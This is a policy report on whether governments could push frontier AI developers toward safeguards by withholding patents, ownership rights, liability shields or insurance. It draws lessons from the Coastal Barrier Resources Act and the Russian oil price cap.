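# Withholding Legal Protections to Influence Frontier AI Development

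## What it means to withhold a legal protection

A government that wants companies to take more care with a dangerous technology can withhold a legal protection from those that don't meet its terms. The technology remains lawful, and these companies may continue their work, but they lose a benefit such as the ability to patent their inventions, enforce their ownership, rely on an immunity from lawsuits or buy insurance. Governments usually take a more direct approach, ordering companies to take more care and punishing those that disobey.

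In AI, the idea concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some of them describe the dangers of AI in strong terms. Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, the document a company files before first selling shares to the public, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

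The withheld protection is the legal benefit at stake, and the condition is what a developer must do to keep or gain it. A condition requires safeguards, such as tests for dangerous abilities, an outside audit, or strong security around the model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief would need them to run a copy of the model.

### How it differs from a ban, a fine and a tax

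A ban makes conduct unlawful and lets the state stop it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that US Senate negotiators were drafting such a bill in September 2026, with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. A developer whose model the government blocks cannot lawfully release it, but one that merely lacks a patent or a liability shield can release its model immediately.

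A fine is money the state collects from someone who has broken a legal duty, and the legislature usually caps the amount in advance. California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they have in place. It limits financial penalties to $1 million, as Schwarcz and Wolff note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). When the state withholds a legal protection, the developer loses whatever that protection was worth to it. No statute sets this amount, which may be billions of dollars for one company and nothing for another.

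When a government withholds a legal protection from an AI developer, the developer's loss benefits private parties rather than the treasury. A rival may copy the unpatented invention, or an injured person may sue. These private parties also do much of the enforcing, by copying or suing. A tax on AI development, such as a fixed charge per unit of computing power, would send money to the treasury, and it would fall on careful and careless developers alike unless the legislature wrote in an exemption.

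These definitions overlap in some cases. A tax break for developers with good safeguards would work much like a conditional protection. If no company could operate without a particular protection, withholding it would amount to a ban.

### What the four protections give a developer today

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited term, normally twenty years from the application, in return for publishing how the invention works. It does not grant permission to use the invention, so a developer without a patent can still use what it has built but loses the power to exclude others.

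Frontier developers value patents very differently. In 2025 Google filed 671 applications for AI patents in the United States, OpenAI filed 27 and Anthropic seven, while DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed none. These counts come from the patent-data firm IFI Claims, as reported in Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026), and Google's covers all of its AI work, not only its largest models. The firm's spokesman attributed part of the gap to companies that rely on trade secrets, which are valuable information that the law protects from theft as long as the owner keeps it secret. The World Intellectual Property Organization interprets OpenAI's small portfolio similarly in *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*. It says the patents cover product features such as code and image generation, but not the basic design of the models.

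A developer that applies for a patent may still not get one. IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026) points out that AI inventions still face challenges in the United States over patent eligibility, which is whether an invention is of a kind that can be patented at all. Some owners have also promised to limit how they use their patents. OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) pledges to use the company's patents "only" in defence, but the pledge lapses against anyone who threatens a claim against OpenAI, helps another party to do so, or harms the company or its users. MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024), a law firm's commentary on an earlier posting of the same words, argues that these exceptions are so broad that little of the promise remains. A patent kept for defence is still valuable because it deters rivals from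 suing, but it would be less valuable if the government refused patents to those rivals as well, since its owner would have less to defend against.

Owning a model means holding a bundle of legal rights. In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*, Ghosh, who directs the university's intellectual property institute, lists the main ones: copyright and trade secret law protect the source code behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI can enforce its terms of service as contracts. A developer can use these rights to sue an employee who leaves with confidential files or a customer who breaks the terms. The rights also let it sell the business or borrow against it, since buyers and lenders want to know that a court would recognise the rights they are acquiring. They matter far more than patents to OpenAI, which has seven patent applications.

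A liability shield is a law that blocks or limits lawsuits for harm. Frontier developers in the United States have no general shield. Under tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. A developer that is negligent in building, storing or releasing a system may therefore have to pay for resulting physical harm or property damage, according to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Websites do have a shield under Section 230, a US statute that limits their liability for what other people post. Willems (2026), in *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice*, treats that protection as something Congress chose to create, and whether it covers an AI system's output as a separate question.

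Insurance, unlike the other three protections, comes from private companies. The policyholder pays a small, certain premium to avoid a large, uncertain loss, and may need the policy to satisfy customers or lenders. The government can permit, forbid or require the cover, or provide it from public funds. Insurers can also press clients to adopt safety measures. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that American fire and building codes come from private standards bodies, one of which fire insurers founded in 1896, and that insurers reinforce the codes in how they grade buildings and price their cover. Cover for the worst AI accidents may not exist. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus warned that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, might lack the capacity to pay.

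Withholding a legal protection affects a developer only if it has or wants that protection. Refusing patents would take nothing from xAI or DeepSeek as they stood in 2025, and very little from Anthropic. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, has already given up the secrecy of those weights, so a threat to their trade secret status would not influence it. Nearly every developer lacks a liability shield, and many would like one, especially as the risk of being sued grows. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Such a law would not itself withhold a protection, but it would increase what developers might concede to get a shield.

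### Three designs

The most direct design removes a protection that developers already have. A statute could bar patents on a training method unless an outside auditor has examined the model it produced, or end trade secret protection for weights stored below some standard of security. The change applies to every developer that uses the protection, whether or not it agreed to anything. This design works only where developers have a protection to lose, which at present means ownership for nearly all frontier developers and patents for a few.

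A government can instead create a safe harbor, a new protection from liability available only to those who meet stated conditions. Ball (2025) proposes one for frontier AI. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that chose to take part, and certified developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, uses the term for a somewhat different arrangement. A company that finds its own violations through systematic audits, discloses them promptly and corrects them could receive reduced penalties or immunity. Serious or bad-faith cases would be excluded.

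Offering a developer a new legal protection in exchange for safeguards has a drawback that removing an existing protection lacks. Victims give up claims they would otherwise have had, and the developer loses whatever reason those claims gave it to be careful. Suppose the fear of lawsuits already leads a company to spend $100 million a year on safety. A safe harbor that requires only $60 million of safeguards would leave the public worse off, with less safety spending and no right to sue. The safe harbor therefore has to require more than liability was already producing. Developers may also decline the offer, and those most likely to decline are those for which the safeguards would be a large change.

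In the remaining design, the developer keeps its general standing, but the government denies legal effect to a certain contract, transfer or registration unless the developer meets the condition. State company law in the United States is a familiar model. A corporation from one state that does business in another without registering there generally cannot sue in the second state's courts until it registers. Its contracts remain valid, but it cannot use those courts to collect a debt. A legislature could treat the sale of access to an unaudited model in the same way. Customers and lenders would then have their own reason to ask for the audit, because few people want to rely on a contract that only one side can enforce.

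### A simple decision rule

Whether any of this changes a developer's behaviour depends on four quantities, and a simple rule shows how they fit together. It is an illustration and leaves a good deal out. Let c be the cost of the safeguards, V the value of the protection to the developer, S the cost of a substitute (whatever the developer can use in the protection's place, such as secrecy in place of a patent), and q the chance that the authorities actually apply the denial to a developer without the safeguards. The developer adopts the safeguards when

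c < q × min(V, S)

where min(V, S) means the smaller of the two. The reasoning runs backwards from the denial. A developer that has lost the protection can do without it, which costs V, or buy the substitute, which costs S, and it will pick the cheaper course. Since the denial comes only with probability q, the expected loss from skipping the safeguards is q times that smaller figure. The developer compares this loss with c.

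Suppose safeguards cost $200 million, the protection is worth $1 billion, and the probability of denial, q, is 0.5. If a substitute for the protection costs $300 million, the expected loss is 0.5 × $300 million = $150 million. This is less than the cost of the safeguards, so the developer skips them, even though the protection is worth five times what they cost. If the substitute costs $900 million, the expected loss rises to $450 million and the developer adopts the safeguards. The threshold is a substitute costing $400 million, which is the cost of the safeguards, c, divided by q.

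Once the substitute costs more than the protection is worth, raising its price further has no effect because the developer would go without either. In the example, that threshold is the expected loss of $500 million. If the substitute costs less than that, a government can close off substitutes or raise q by checking more often. With a substitute that costs $300 million, q would have to exceed two thirds before the developer complied.

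The rule assumes that a developer with the safeguards always keeps the protection. But courts and agencies make mistakes, and a mistaken denial weakens the incentive just as a missed violation does. If the authorities wrongly deny protection to three in ten careful developers in the example of the $900 million substitute, safeguards lower the chance of denial only from 0.5 to 0.3. That reduction of 0.2 is worth $180 million, so the developer skips the safeguards. The rule also assumes that the company is indifferent to risk and gets no other benefit from the safeguards. A developer that would have tested its models anyway meets the condition at no extra cost, but the condition hasn't changed its behavior.

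### When the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets

For a liability shield, V is the expected cost of the lawsuits it would block, and lawsuits cannot take more than a company has. A party is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, since either takes everything. Similarly, an electric company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company can lose at most that $100 million. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

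Suppose a frontier AI model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. A firm with $300 billion in assets can lose at most $300 billion, so its expected loss is only $300 million a year. The victims, or whoever comes to their aid, bear the remaining $700 million.

A hypothetical $300 billion is generous by current standards. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, and its share sale was expected to raise around $61 billion more, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*. Its owners also stand to lose the company's market value beyond its cash, which gives them another reason to be cautious. However, Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, and in a bankruptcy the suppliers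 of that computing power could compete with victims for the same money.

A safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of disaster would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so society would benefit if the firm adopted it. Under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, the firm would not adopt it, because the safeguard would cut its $300 million expected liability by only $150 million. Under negligence, a company that took proper care owes nothing. If a court would count the safeguard as proper care, the firm would adopt it, because spending $200 million would remove the entire $300 million liability. Shavell shows that, in general, a negligence rule makes the judgment-proof problem less severe but does not eliminate it. A safe harbor has the same all-or-nothing form, which is a real argument for it. But if the safeguard cost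 $400 million a year, the firm would refuse it under either rule, even though society would still gain from it.

Insurance could in principle close the gap, because a fully insured firm pays a premium that reflects the whole expected harm. But a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of coverage spends 70 percent of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on others. The AI firm would likewise spend $700 million of a fair $1 billion premium on such losses. A threat to withhold catastrophe coverage is therefore weak, even though the firm may want a policy for ordinary claims. If the firm does buy insurance, the effect on its care depends on whether the insurer can observe its precautions and price them. If the insurer cannot, the firm may become less careful than it was without insurance.

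The largest harms fall outside these calculations. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* observes that an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Human extinction would leave nobody to sue. As a partial answer, a post from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, suggests that courts could award punitive damages, which are sums beyond compensation, in near misses where the harm was small enough to pay for but came from the same source as the uninsurable danger. The developer would then bear some of the cost of the larger risk in advance. The post concedes that this does nothing about dangers that give no warning.

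Withholding patents and enforceable ownership avoids the judgment-proof problem, because the developer loses these protections when it fails the condition, before any accident and regardless of its assets. But the size of the loss doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is. A developer with a $1 billion patent portfolio would lose $1 billion whether its model could do $1 million of harm or $1 trillion.

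## Flood insurance withheld from coastal building

Coastal barriers are low islands and spits of sand that shelter the mainland from storms. They shift with the waves, which makes them hazardous to build on, but for decades the US government helped people build there. It sold subsidised flood insurance and helped pay for bridges, sewers and rebuilding after hurricanes. The Coastal Barrier Resources Act of 1982 ended most of this help on designated stretches of undeveloped coast. Owners there may still build, but at their own expense and risk.

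Congress began with 186 areas, called units, totaling about 453,000 acres. A unit had to have fewer than one building per five acres of land above high tide, as Onda, Branham and colleagues explain in *Does removal of federal subsidies discourage urban development?* Inside the units, federal agencies may not pay for new roads, bridges or water systems, guarantee home loans or provide most disaster aid. Owners of new buildings cannot buy cover from the National Flood Insurance Program, which writes roughly 90 percent of American flood policies, according to E&E News' *Reagan-era coastal law is a model for climate-friendly development*. The law makes exceptions for emergencies, military activity and the repair of essential roads.

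The Act gives owners no way to qualify for flood insurance, so a house on tall, strong pilings is as ineligible as a flimsy one. Its history is therefore evidence on whether people do less of something when the government withdraws its support, but much weaker evidence on whether they would take more care to get the support back, which is the aim of most AI proposals.

### How much building the Act prevented

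Congress chose land that was nearly empty in 1982, and some of it would have stayed empty without the Act. Comparing it with the rest of the coast would therefore exaggerate the Act's effect. In a 2024 study in *Nature Climate Change*, Hannah Druckenmiller and four co-authors instead looked for land that Congress could have designated but did not.

*Can Removing Development Subsidies Promote Adaptation?*, an early draft by Druckenmiller, Liao and colleagues (2022), describes the method. The researchers divided the land within two kilometres of the sea into squares 300 metres across and recorded each square's ground cover, elevation, distance from the sea and level of development around 1982. They used machine learning to join neighbouring squares with similar features into larger areas, much as planners had drawn the official units by hand. They then kept the areas that most resembled the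 units, matching first on land cover, elevation and development, and then on roads, nearby population, income and other characteristics. They left out any land within two kilometres of a unit, because the Act might have changed what people built there.

The designated areas had 83 percent fewer buildings per acre than the comparison areas, according to *Fewer Federal Incentives May Help At-Risk Communities Adapt to Climate Change* (2024), a summary from Resources for the Future, the research institute where four of the five authors worked. They also had 41 percent less built-up surface, which includes roads and car parks. Matching can balance only the characteristics that researchers observe, so some of the gap may come from differences missing from the data, such as owners who never meant to sell.

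Some of the building moved to neighbouring areas, where the same study found that the Act raised the density of development by 37 percent, as reported in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Studies Examine the Effectiveness of the Coastal Barrier Resources Act*. These areas are generally larger than the units, so a smaller percentage can represent a similar number of houses. If a unit would have had 100 houses without the Act and the land around it 200, an 83 percent fall would remove 83 houses from the unit and a 37 percent rise would add 74 around it, a net loss of only nine.

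The move still reduced flood damage. Despite the extra houses, annual flood insurance claims per acre in the neighbouring areas were 40 to 64 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, probably because the empty barriers absorbed floodwater. The Fish and Wildlife Service estimates the saving to the federal government at $930 million a year.

Onda and colleagues had earlier found a smaller difference. They used aerial photographs from 2014 to 2016 to compare 1,385,552 parcels in eight southeastern and Gulf states. Excluding parks and other protected land, buildings covered about 26 percent of the average parcel outside the units and 14 percent inside, a reduction of a little under half. Within the same county, the gap was about six percentage points.

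Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two teams measured development. An average over parcels counts a small building lot as heavily as a large empty tract, and unprotected parcels inside the units averaged 11.2 hectares, against 0.3 outside. A count of buildings per acre weights each parcel by its area. The eight states also leave out Delaware, New York and Rhode Island, which were among the states where the Act was most effective. Onda and colleagues did not claim to have measured the Act's effect, because Congress had selected the units for being empty.

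Several of the same researchers later tried to isolate the cause. In *Removing federal subsidies from high-hazard coastal areas slows development*, Branham, Kaza and colleagues compared land on either side of the boundaries in five states. Between 1980 and 2016, density rose by 0.80 buildings per hectare outside the line and by 0.18 inside. The gap shrank by 44 percent when they redrew the boundary 100 metres further out, and by 67 percent when they redrew it 100 metres further in. This suggests that the legal boundary, and not only the quality of the land, affected development. However, if the Act causes a house to be built outside the line instead of inside, this method counts it twice, as a loss inside and a gain outside. The more distant comparison areas in the 2024 study avoid this double counting and still show a reduction of similar size.

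Officials gave the Act much less credit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, mapped buildings in 91 randomly chosen units for its report *Coastal Barrier Resources System* (2007). It estimated that 84 percent of all units had gained no new buildings. Federal and local officials attributed this mainly to unsuitable ground, poor access, state laws and conservation groups that owned the land. They were probably right about many units. In 21 of the 77 counties that Onda and colleagues examined, very little was built on either side of the line. But the comparison areas in the 2024 study were also low-lying and sparsely built in 1982, and many more people later built there. The Act probably made the most difference where people wanted to build and were otherwise able to.

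### Places where people built anyway

In some units, buyers valued the location more than the federal help they had lost. The unit at North Bethany Beach in Delaware, within driving distance of Washington and Baltimore, had two houses in 1982. By October 1990, 74 houses had permits, according to GAO's *Coastal Barriers* (1992). Cape San Blas in Florida gained at least 900 buildings between its designation and 2007. Currituck Banks in North Carolina gained at least 400 houses, although only four-wheel-drive vehicles can reach its beach. By 2016, 13 percent of the units in the eight southeastern and Gulf states had become too densely built to qualify for designation.

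State and local governments sometimes replaced the federal help that was withheld. Branham and colleagues recount that at North Topsail Beach in North Carolina, the county provided a water line and the state paid to move a highway, which helped make a resort possible. A county collects property tax from a new resort, while the federal government pays for much of the hurricane damage. In some states, designated land had more building than the comparison areas. Resources for the Future reports that the researchers suspect state and local subsidies were the cause but did not establish this.

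Other states reinforced the Act. Maine and Massachusetts do not allow state funds to encourage development on barrier beaches, and Rhode Island requires a permit for any coastal project. The parcel data suggest that the Act works well in combination with other protections. Buildings covered about 17 percent of the average parcel that had only another protection, such as park status, about 14 percent where only the Act applied, and about 1 percent where both applied. Some of this difference arises because governments tend to protect land that nobody has built on.

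Developers also tried to recover the benefits through politics. The main owner of Deer Island, Mississippi, told GAO's auditors that he could not build his planned cabins and marina without federal flood insurance and other aid, and that he was trying to have the island removed from the system. In 1990 Congress exempted the South Padre Island unit in Texas, where developers had proposed a 10,000-unit resort, from some of the restrictions.

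### Federal policies on ineligible houses

The government also insured some homes that the Act excluded. For its 1992 audit, GAO checked 250 homes in five units and found federal flood policies on 42. After adjusting for the units' different sizes, it estimated that about 9 percent of homes there had coverage, worth about $12.2 million in total. The share was much higher in two units, with 23 of 74 homes insured at North Bethany Beach and 10 of 26 at Vero Beach, Florida.

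The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the insurance program, disputed the count. It confirmed that 16 policies were still in force even though Congress had forbidden them, but said that 18 of the others covered homes outside the units. GAO could not verify this because FEMA did not provide the details.

Private companies sold most of these policies on the government's behalf. Some relied on county records that did not show the units, and one complained that the official maps were too imprecise near the boundaries. FEMA added that an owner could sue an agent who wrongly refused cover, which gave agents a reason to approve doubtful cases. Federal agencies also had to certify each year that they were obeying the Act, but the 11 that GAO contacted had submitted fewer than half of the required statements.

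According to GAO, FEMA began checking policies by computer mapping in 1998 but decided that reviewing all existing policies in the units would cost too much. The 2007 audit still found 73 policies on ineligible properties, with a total value of about $20 million. FEMA's software could not locate 20 of them on a map. The Fish and Wildlife Service, which keeps the official maps, typically took a year to decide whether a property was inside a unit, and 544 addresses were awaiting a decision in January 2007. FEMA said it would probably catch such errors when an owner made a claim, and would then refund the premiums instead of paying the claim. Refusing the claim would protect the treasury, but it would come too late to discourage the owner from building.

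### Whether the same approach would work on frontier AI

A builder who wants a particular beach must accept the law that applies there, but a frontier AI company can train its next model in another country or put its patents in a foreign subsidiary. It may still need American customers and chips. Tankers carrying Russian oil are a closer comparison in this respect because they can also move between jurisdictions.

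Relocation also affects safety differently for houses and AI development. A house moved inland from a coastal barrier is usually safer, and the land it leaves behind protects its neighbours. An AI model that could help someone attack a power grid is as dangerous to the United States if it is trained abroad as if it is trained at home. If the law pushed 83 percent of risky development out of one country and most of it resumed elsewhere, the danger would hardly fall. It could rise if the work went to less careful companies.

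The units have boundaries on a map, so eligibility depends mainly on where a house stands and when its owner built it. Officials still made mistakes for decades. It is harder to judge whether a developer has tested a model adequately, and two competent auditors could disagree. A threshold of computing power would be easier to apply, but it would identify the most powerful models without showing which were safe. It would also need frequent revision. Only Congress can change the coastal boundaries, and in October 2023 it had still not decided on changes that officials recommended for the Northeast in 2022 (Congressional Research Service, 2023).

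The Act withdrew insurance, infrastructure money and disaster aid together, and the studies measure their combined effect. Withdrawing insurance alone might have achieved much less. GAO concluded in an earlier audit that federal flood insurance was only "a marginal added incentive" to build on the flood plains it examined, not the principal reason. Under the decision rule, a developer that loses several protections loses the smaller of V and S for each. Suppose these losses are $150 million for patents, $200 million for a liability shield and $150 million for enforceable contracts. With a 0.5 chance of denial, the expected loss of all three is $250 million, which would justify safeguards that cost $200 million, although no single loss would. The total would be lower if one substitute, such as moving abroad, could replace several protections at once. A legislature would also have to amend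 several bodies of law, and other governments could offer the benefits it withdrew, as some counties did on the coast.

The loss of federal flood insurance mattered most once lenders required cover. During most of the building boom, lenders in several units did not require flood insurance, and private policies cost about the same as federal ones. Then FEMA classified more of the land as a special flood hazard area, which made insurance a requirement for a mortgage, and private prices rose. A banker in Cape San Blas told GAO that a $250,000 home outside the unit could get federal cover for $470 a year, while private cover inside the unit cost between $5,070 and $12,500. A local official said that property values in the Cape San Blas unit had fallen by 30 percent since the change there in 2002. Similarly, losing a legal protection would affect a frontier developer more if its customers or lenders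 refused to deal with it without that protection.

The government has less to withhold from AI developers because it does not provide their insurance, and some substitutes for legal protection, such as secrecy, are cheaper. Frontier developers are also rich enough to bear losses that would stop a smaller company. Wealth may also have mattered on the coast. Houses built inside the units were larger than others in the same county and sold for about a fifth more per square foot, and Onda and colleagues suggest that the buyers may have been those who could afford other insurance.

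Subsidised flood insurance is worth more to an owner where floods are more likely, so withdrawing it does the most to discourage building on the most dangerous land. Withholding patents would not discourage the most dangerous AI models more than others, because a patent's value to a developer doesn't depend on how dangerous its model is.

Congress also acted before many people had built in the units, aiming to steer new construction away from places "where development was not yet found" (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2002). Taking a benefit from people who already rely on it is harder. When GAO asked the Department of Veterans Affairs in 2007 to cancel 11 home loan guarantees it had issued in the units by mistake, the department refused because of the harm to veterans and lenders. Many businesses already depend on frontier developers' models. A law that withheld protections only from models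 trained after a certain date would spare those businesses, but would give developers no new reason to secure their existing models.

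## Insurance withheld from tankers carrying Russian oil

Owners on the protected American coast could do nothing to regain federal flood insurance, but exporters of Russian oil can keep Western insurance for their cargoes by selling at a low enough price. The exporters' case is therefore a better test of whether a condition changes conduct. Since December 2022, the G7, the European Union and Australia have allowed their companies to insure, finance or carry Russian crude bound for other countries only if the buyer pays no more than a set price, initially $60 a barrel. The coalition wanted to reduce Russia's income after the invasion of Ukraine without taking Russian oil off the world market.

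### How the price cap works

A tanker accident can cost far more than the tanker. The owner may have to clean up an oil spill, remove a wreck or compensate an injured crew. Most owners insure against these liabilities through protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, non-profit insurers run by the shipowners they cover. Twelve clubs insure about 87 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to evidence their umbrella body, the International Group of P&I Clubs (2024), gave to a UK parliamentary inquiry. The price cap depended on that dominance and on similar Western strength in shipping and finance.

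A Western insurance club that knowingly covers oil sold above the price cap breaks the law, but a shipowner with no ties to coalition countries may lawfully carry the same oil with other insurance. The cap is therefore an ordinary prohibition with penalties for the insurer, while for the exporter it means the loss of a protection, Western cover.

Insurers rarely see what a refinery paid for its oil. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2022), therefore divided companies into three tiers according to what they normally know about the price. Suppose a trader buys Russian crude at $58 a barrel for a refinery in India. The trader is in the first tier and must keep invoices, contracts or receipts that show the price. The bank that finances the deal is in the second tier and must ask for those papers or, where that is impractical, obtain an attestation, which is a signed statement that the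 price was within the cap. The shipowner and the insurer are in the third tier and need only the attestation.

A company gets a safe harbor if it follows these steps in good faith, makes the checks customary in its trade and keeps the records for five years. OFAC will not penalise an insurer that reasonably relied on a trader's lie. The cap stops applying once the crude has cleared customs abroad and stayed on land, or once a foreign refinery has turned it into another product, such as diesel. Refined products that leave Russia by sea have separate caps.

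### Attestations that insurers could not check

In its evidence, the insurers' International Group called the trader's attestation "merely a self-declaration" and said that its clubs could not assess whether the information was true. Published prices gave reason to doubt it. Insurance Journal's *Key Insurer Says Russia Oil Price Cap Increasingly Unenforceable* pointed out in 2024 that Urals, Russia's main export grade, had traded far above $60 for months while shipments continued.

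Because the cap excludes freight and insurance, traders could evade it by hiding part of the oil's price in the shipping bill. If a barrel is worth $72 and the cap is $60, a trader can charge $60 for the oil and $20 for shipping that costs $8. The invoice for the oil looks lawful, and a seller that controls the shipping company still collects the full $72. OFAC had warned from the start that inflated freight charges would be a sign of evasion. In February 2024 the coalition began to require an attestation for every voyage and, on request, an itemised list of these extra costs. *Price Cap Attestations* (Davies, 2024) explained these requirements to the members of West, one of the clubs. But the same traders supplied the lists, so the clubs were no better able to check them.

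The extent of cheating is uncertain. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) alleged that eight tankers with British P&I insurance carried crude above the cap between October and December 2023. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK-insured tankers allegedly ship Russian oil above price cap violating EU/G7 sanctions* (2024), CREA estimated that these sales brought Russia an extra £87 million. Many more tankers left the P&I clubs altogether.

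### How Russia replaced Western insurance

The International Group estimated that by March 2024, about 800 tankers had left its clubs "as a direct result" of the cap, which had begun fifteen months earlier. The clubs had a commercial interest in lighter rules, but they were well placed to count their own former members. They warned that stricter duties would drive away more tankers.

Many of these tankers joined the shadow fleet, a loose name for the mostly old ships that carry Russian oil outside Western oversight. Buyers linked to Russia acquired ageing vessels through companies with obscure owners for a reported $14 billion, according to *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, a 2026 commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute. Russian insurers provided some of the fleet's cover. The UK sanctioned one of them, Ingosstrakh, in June 2024, and the EU sanctioned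 another, Soglasie, in April 2026.

Flags were harder to replace than insurance. Every ship needs a country of registration, and Western diplomats persuaded Panama and several other countries to remove hundreds of shadow tankers from their registers. Some owners moved to laxer registers, and others claimed flags they had no right to fly. A ship with a false flag is legally stateless, so foreign navies can board it more easily, and several European countries have boarded such ships. In late 2025 Russia began putting some of the tankers on its own register, and boarding those risks a confrontation with Russia. RUSI reports that the transfers slowed after January 2026, perhaps because Russia did not want to be responsible for the whole fleet, but Ukraine was still complaining of new transfers in December.

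RUSI estimates that the shadow fleet carries nearly 70 percent of Russia's seaborne crude, but does not define the fleet. S&P Global, a market-data company, classes a tanker as G7-linked if its flag, owner or operator is from the G7 countries or their allies, or if a Western club insures it. It treats the remaining tankers as mainly, though not entirely, shadow fleet. The International Group's definition covers ships that carry Russian oil outside the coalition's jurisdiction, whether the oil costs more or less than the cap. The EU's legal list reached 673 vessels in July 2026. The KSE Institute, a research body in Kyiv, tracked 166 shadow tankers carrying Russian oil in August 2026.

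### What the tankers did when the price moved

If the price condition on insurance has an effect, Western-linked tankers should carry more Russian crude when its market price is below the cap than when it is above. Prices swung widely enough in late 2025 and early 2026 to test this. The following figures come from S&P Global and cover crude only. The cap shown is the one that applied in the EU and UK, while the American cap stayed at $60.

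| Month | Price of Urals crude per barrel | EU cap | Share of Russian crude exports on G7-linked tankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $52.18 (14 November) | $47.60 | 24.4% |
| December 2025 | $30.69 (16 December) | $47.60 | 27.1% |
| January 2026 | $34.44 (15 January) | $47.60 | 23.0% |
| February 2026 | $39.17 (average) | $44.10 | 29.2% |
| March 2026 | $71.25 (average) | $44.10 | 20.3% |

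The clearest change came in March, when war between the United States and Iran had closed off most Persian Gulf oil and the price of Urals jumped above every coalition country's cap. Lin (2026) reports in *G7 crude tankers withdraw from Russia with Urals rising above price cap* that the G7-linked share fell to its lowest in ten months. Greek operators alone cut their loadings from 551,000 to 379,000 barrels a day. A temporary American waiver also made it less risky for buyers to use sanctioned tankers that month, which may account for part of the fall.

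The return had begun as the price dropped in December, and the share reached 31.9 percent in the first two weeks of January, according to Lin (2026). But over the whole month it was only 23 percent. Western shipowners were still allowed to carry Russian crude, because its price was well below the cap, but they had less reason to do so. Other work had become more profitable. The United States had taken control of Venezuela's oil exports, which moved to mainstream tankers, and average earnings for one common size of tanker rose from about $48,000 a day to $83,000 within three weeks (Lin, 2026). Drones had also hit two Greek tankers near a Russian port.

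Even in March, when the average price was $27 above the EU cap, a fifth of the crude travelled on G7-linked tankers. Some of these cargoes may have come from contracts signed before prices rose, and others may have had false papers. The shipping data cannot be used to distinguish between the two.

A Reuters report published by MarineLink as *EU Proposes Sweeping Sanctions on Russian Crude Exports* (2026) put Western tankers' share of Russia's "oil" at over a third in February 2026, higher than S&P Global's figure for crude. One likely reason is that "oil" includes refined products such as diesel. Insurance Journal's much lower figure of 16 percent for April 2024 is the share of all Russian cargoes that had insurance from an International Group club.

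The tankers' movements show that many Western shipowners obeyed the cap, but the cap was meant to change the price at which Russia sold its oil. Russia exported 3.4 million barrels of crude a day in both January, when the oil was cheap, and March, when it was expensive. Western ships carried more of the oil when compliance cost nothing, and other ships took over when compliance would have cost Russia a large part of the price.

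The decision rule from the start of the report explains why. For a Russian exporter, the cost of meeting the condition is the gap between the market price and the cap, which was zero in February and about $27 a barrel in March. The substitute is the shadow fleet, which reportedly cost $14 billion. That is less than $3 a barrel when spread over five years of carrying 2.7 million barrels a day, roughly what tankers without G7 links carried in March. Running old ships on roundabout routes adds to this, but the total would have to reach about $27 a barrel, nine times as much, before selling at the cap became cheaper.

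### Whether the cap achieved anything

In 2024, American and European officials considered the price cap a success because Russia earned less while its oil kept flowing and the world avoided a price shock, according to gCaptain's *Western Insurers Say Russian Oil Price Cap Pushing More Ships to Shadow*. Lloyd's List's *‘Leaky’ Russia oil price cap being ‘breached left and right’* reported that RUSI told the UK inquiry the cap was working better than sceptics suggested. By 2026, RUSI was calling the cap ineffective. Isaac Levi, an analyst at CREA, said it had "failed to achieve its intended goals" and blamed weak enforcement, poor design and widespread evasion.

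Russia's oil and gas revenue fell by 24 percent in 2025, to its lowest level since 2020 (Liboreiro, 2026, *Why the EU wants to end the price cap on Russian oil*). The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, put the fall in energy revenue in early 2026 at about 40 percent (Shipping Telegraph, *New EU sanctions package against Russia targets bunkering services*). These figures are weak evidence of the cap's effect, because a stronger rouble, weaker world demand and American sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies also reduced revenue in 2025. For much of early 2026 the market price was below the cap, so the cap could not have been holding it down. Steady exports are also weak evidence that the cap worked, since the oil would have kept flowing even if the cap had no effect.

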